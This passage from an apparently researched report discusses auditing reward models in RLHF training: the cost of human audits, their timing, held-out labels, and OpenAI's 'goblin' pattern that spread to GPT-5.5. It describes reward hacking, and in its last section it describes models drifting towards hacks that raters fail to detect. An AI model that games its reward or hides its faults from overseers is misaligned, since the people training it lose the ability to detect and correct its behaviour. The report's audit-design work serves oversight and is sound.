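OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts of the two episodes whether people routinely judge high-reward training answers, or how many of those answers they find faulty. Meta's list of routine evaluations doesn't include such a check either. Companies may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't learn from these documents how well a tail audit works in a large commercial pipeline.

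### Cost and delay

An audit of 500 answers, with two raters spending two minutes on each, takes about 33 hours of work. Its 1,000 judgments equal less than 0.1% of the comparisons Meta collected for *Llama 2*, but nearly a quarter of the roughly 4,400 online comparisons Anthropic's 2022 project collected each week. Expert audits cost more, as does the larger batch of labels that may be needed after a bad result.

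Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider the compute needed to retrain a reward model fully at each iteration prohibitive. They instead update only a small part of the reward model during training, using the policy's internal activations and no new human labels. On a standard test of chat answers, this raised the policies' win rates by 5 to 8 percentage points.

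The method can't replace an audit, because it learns from pairs made up of the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If a hack gets the highest score, it becomes the better answer in the training pair. Human labels can correct that mistake, and full retraining is practical if developers do it between rounds, as Anthropic and Meta did, instead of at every step.

Raters can also finish an audit during some full-scale runs. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest *Llama 2* model took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours. Twenty raters could finish the 500-answer audit in under two hours. Short runs like those on LeetCode leave less time for an audit but take little compute to repeat. In longer runs, developers can pause at a checkpoint if they suspect a serious fault.

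Delay does more harm when nobody has started investigating. OpenAI first saw the goblin pattern clearly in November 2025 but found its cause only after noticing a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it learned the pattern too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex. A routine comparison of high-reward answers might have exposed the cause before GPT-5.5's training began.

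### Using the same labels twice

Developers will want to train the reward model on the answers their raters have judged. Once they do, good performance on those answers no longer shows that the model is reliable. They can set aside a random part of the audit before looking at the results, keeping all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split. If they set aside half of 250 top-band labels, the standard error of a 15% fault rate rises from 2.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

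Held-out labels show whether retraining fixed the old faults, but the next policy may have new ones. In the first set of comparisons from Nie and colleagues, reward models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the next batch than on the latest batch in their training data. An old test set would have missed that drop, so each audit needs fresh answers from the current policy. Developers can then train on the labels from earlier audits without contaminating the new one.

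Developers can use a single batch of comparisons for both measurement and training if they measure first. For *Llama 2*, Meta drew answers from both the new and the previous model when it collected its next batch. The votes showed whether the new version was better, and the developers could then use them as training data.

### Faults that raters miss

Retraining on raters' judgments removes the faults they notice, but the policy may keep or develop others. The AI Alignment Forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (CoT means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) warns that selecting against observed hacks may push a model towards hacks that are more likely to go undetected. The same raters could then find no faults in a later audit even though the policy has not improved.

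Some of these faults show up only in counts across thousands of answers. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. A simple program is better than a person at catching other faults, such as dead links.

Developers should also keep some checks out of training, as Meta did with its second reward model, so that the policy doesn't learn to satisfy all of them. The known bad answers they mix into the next audit should come from the retrained policy, not the earlier one.
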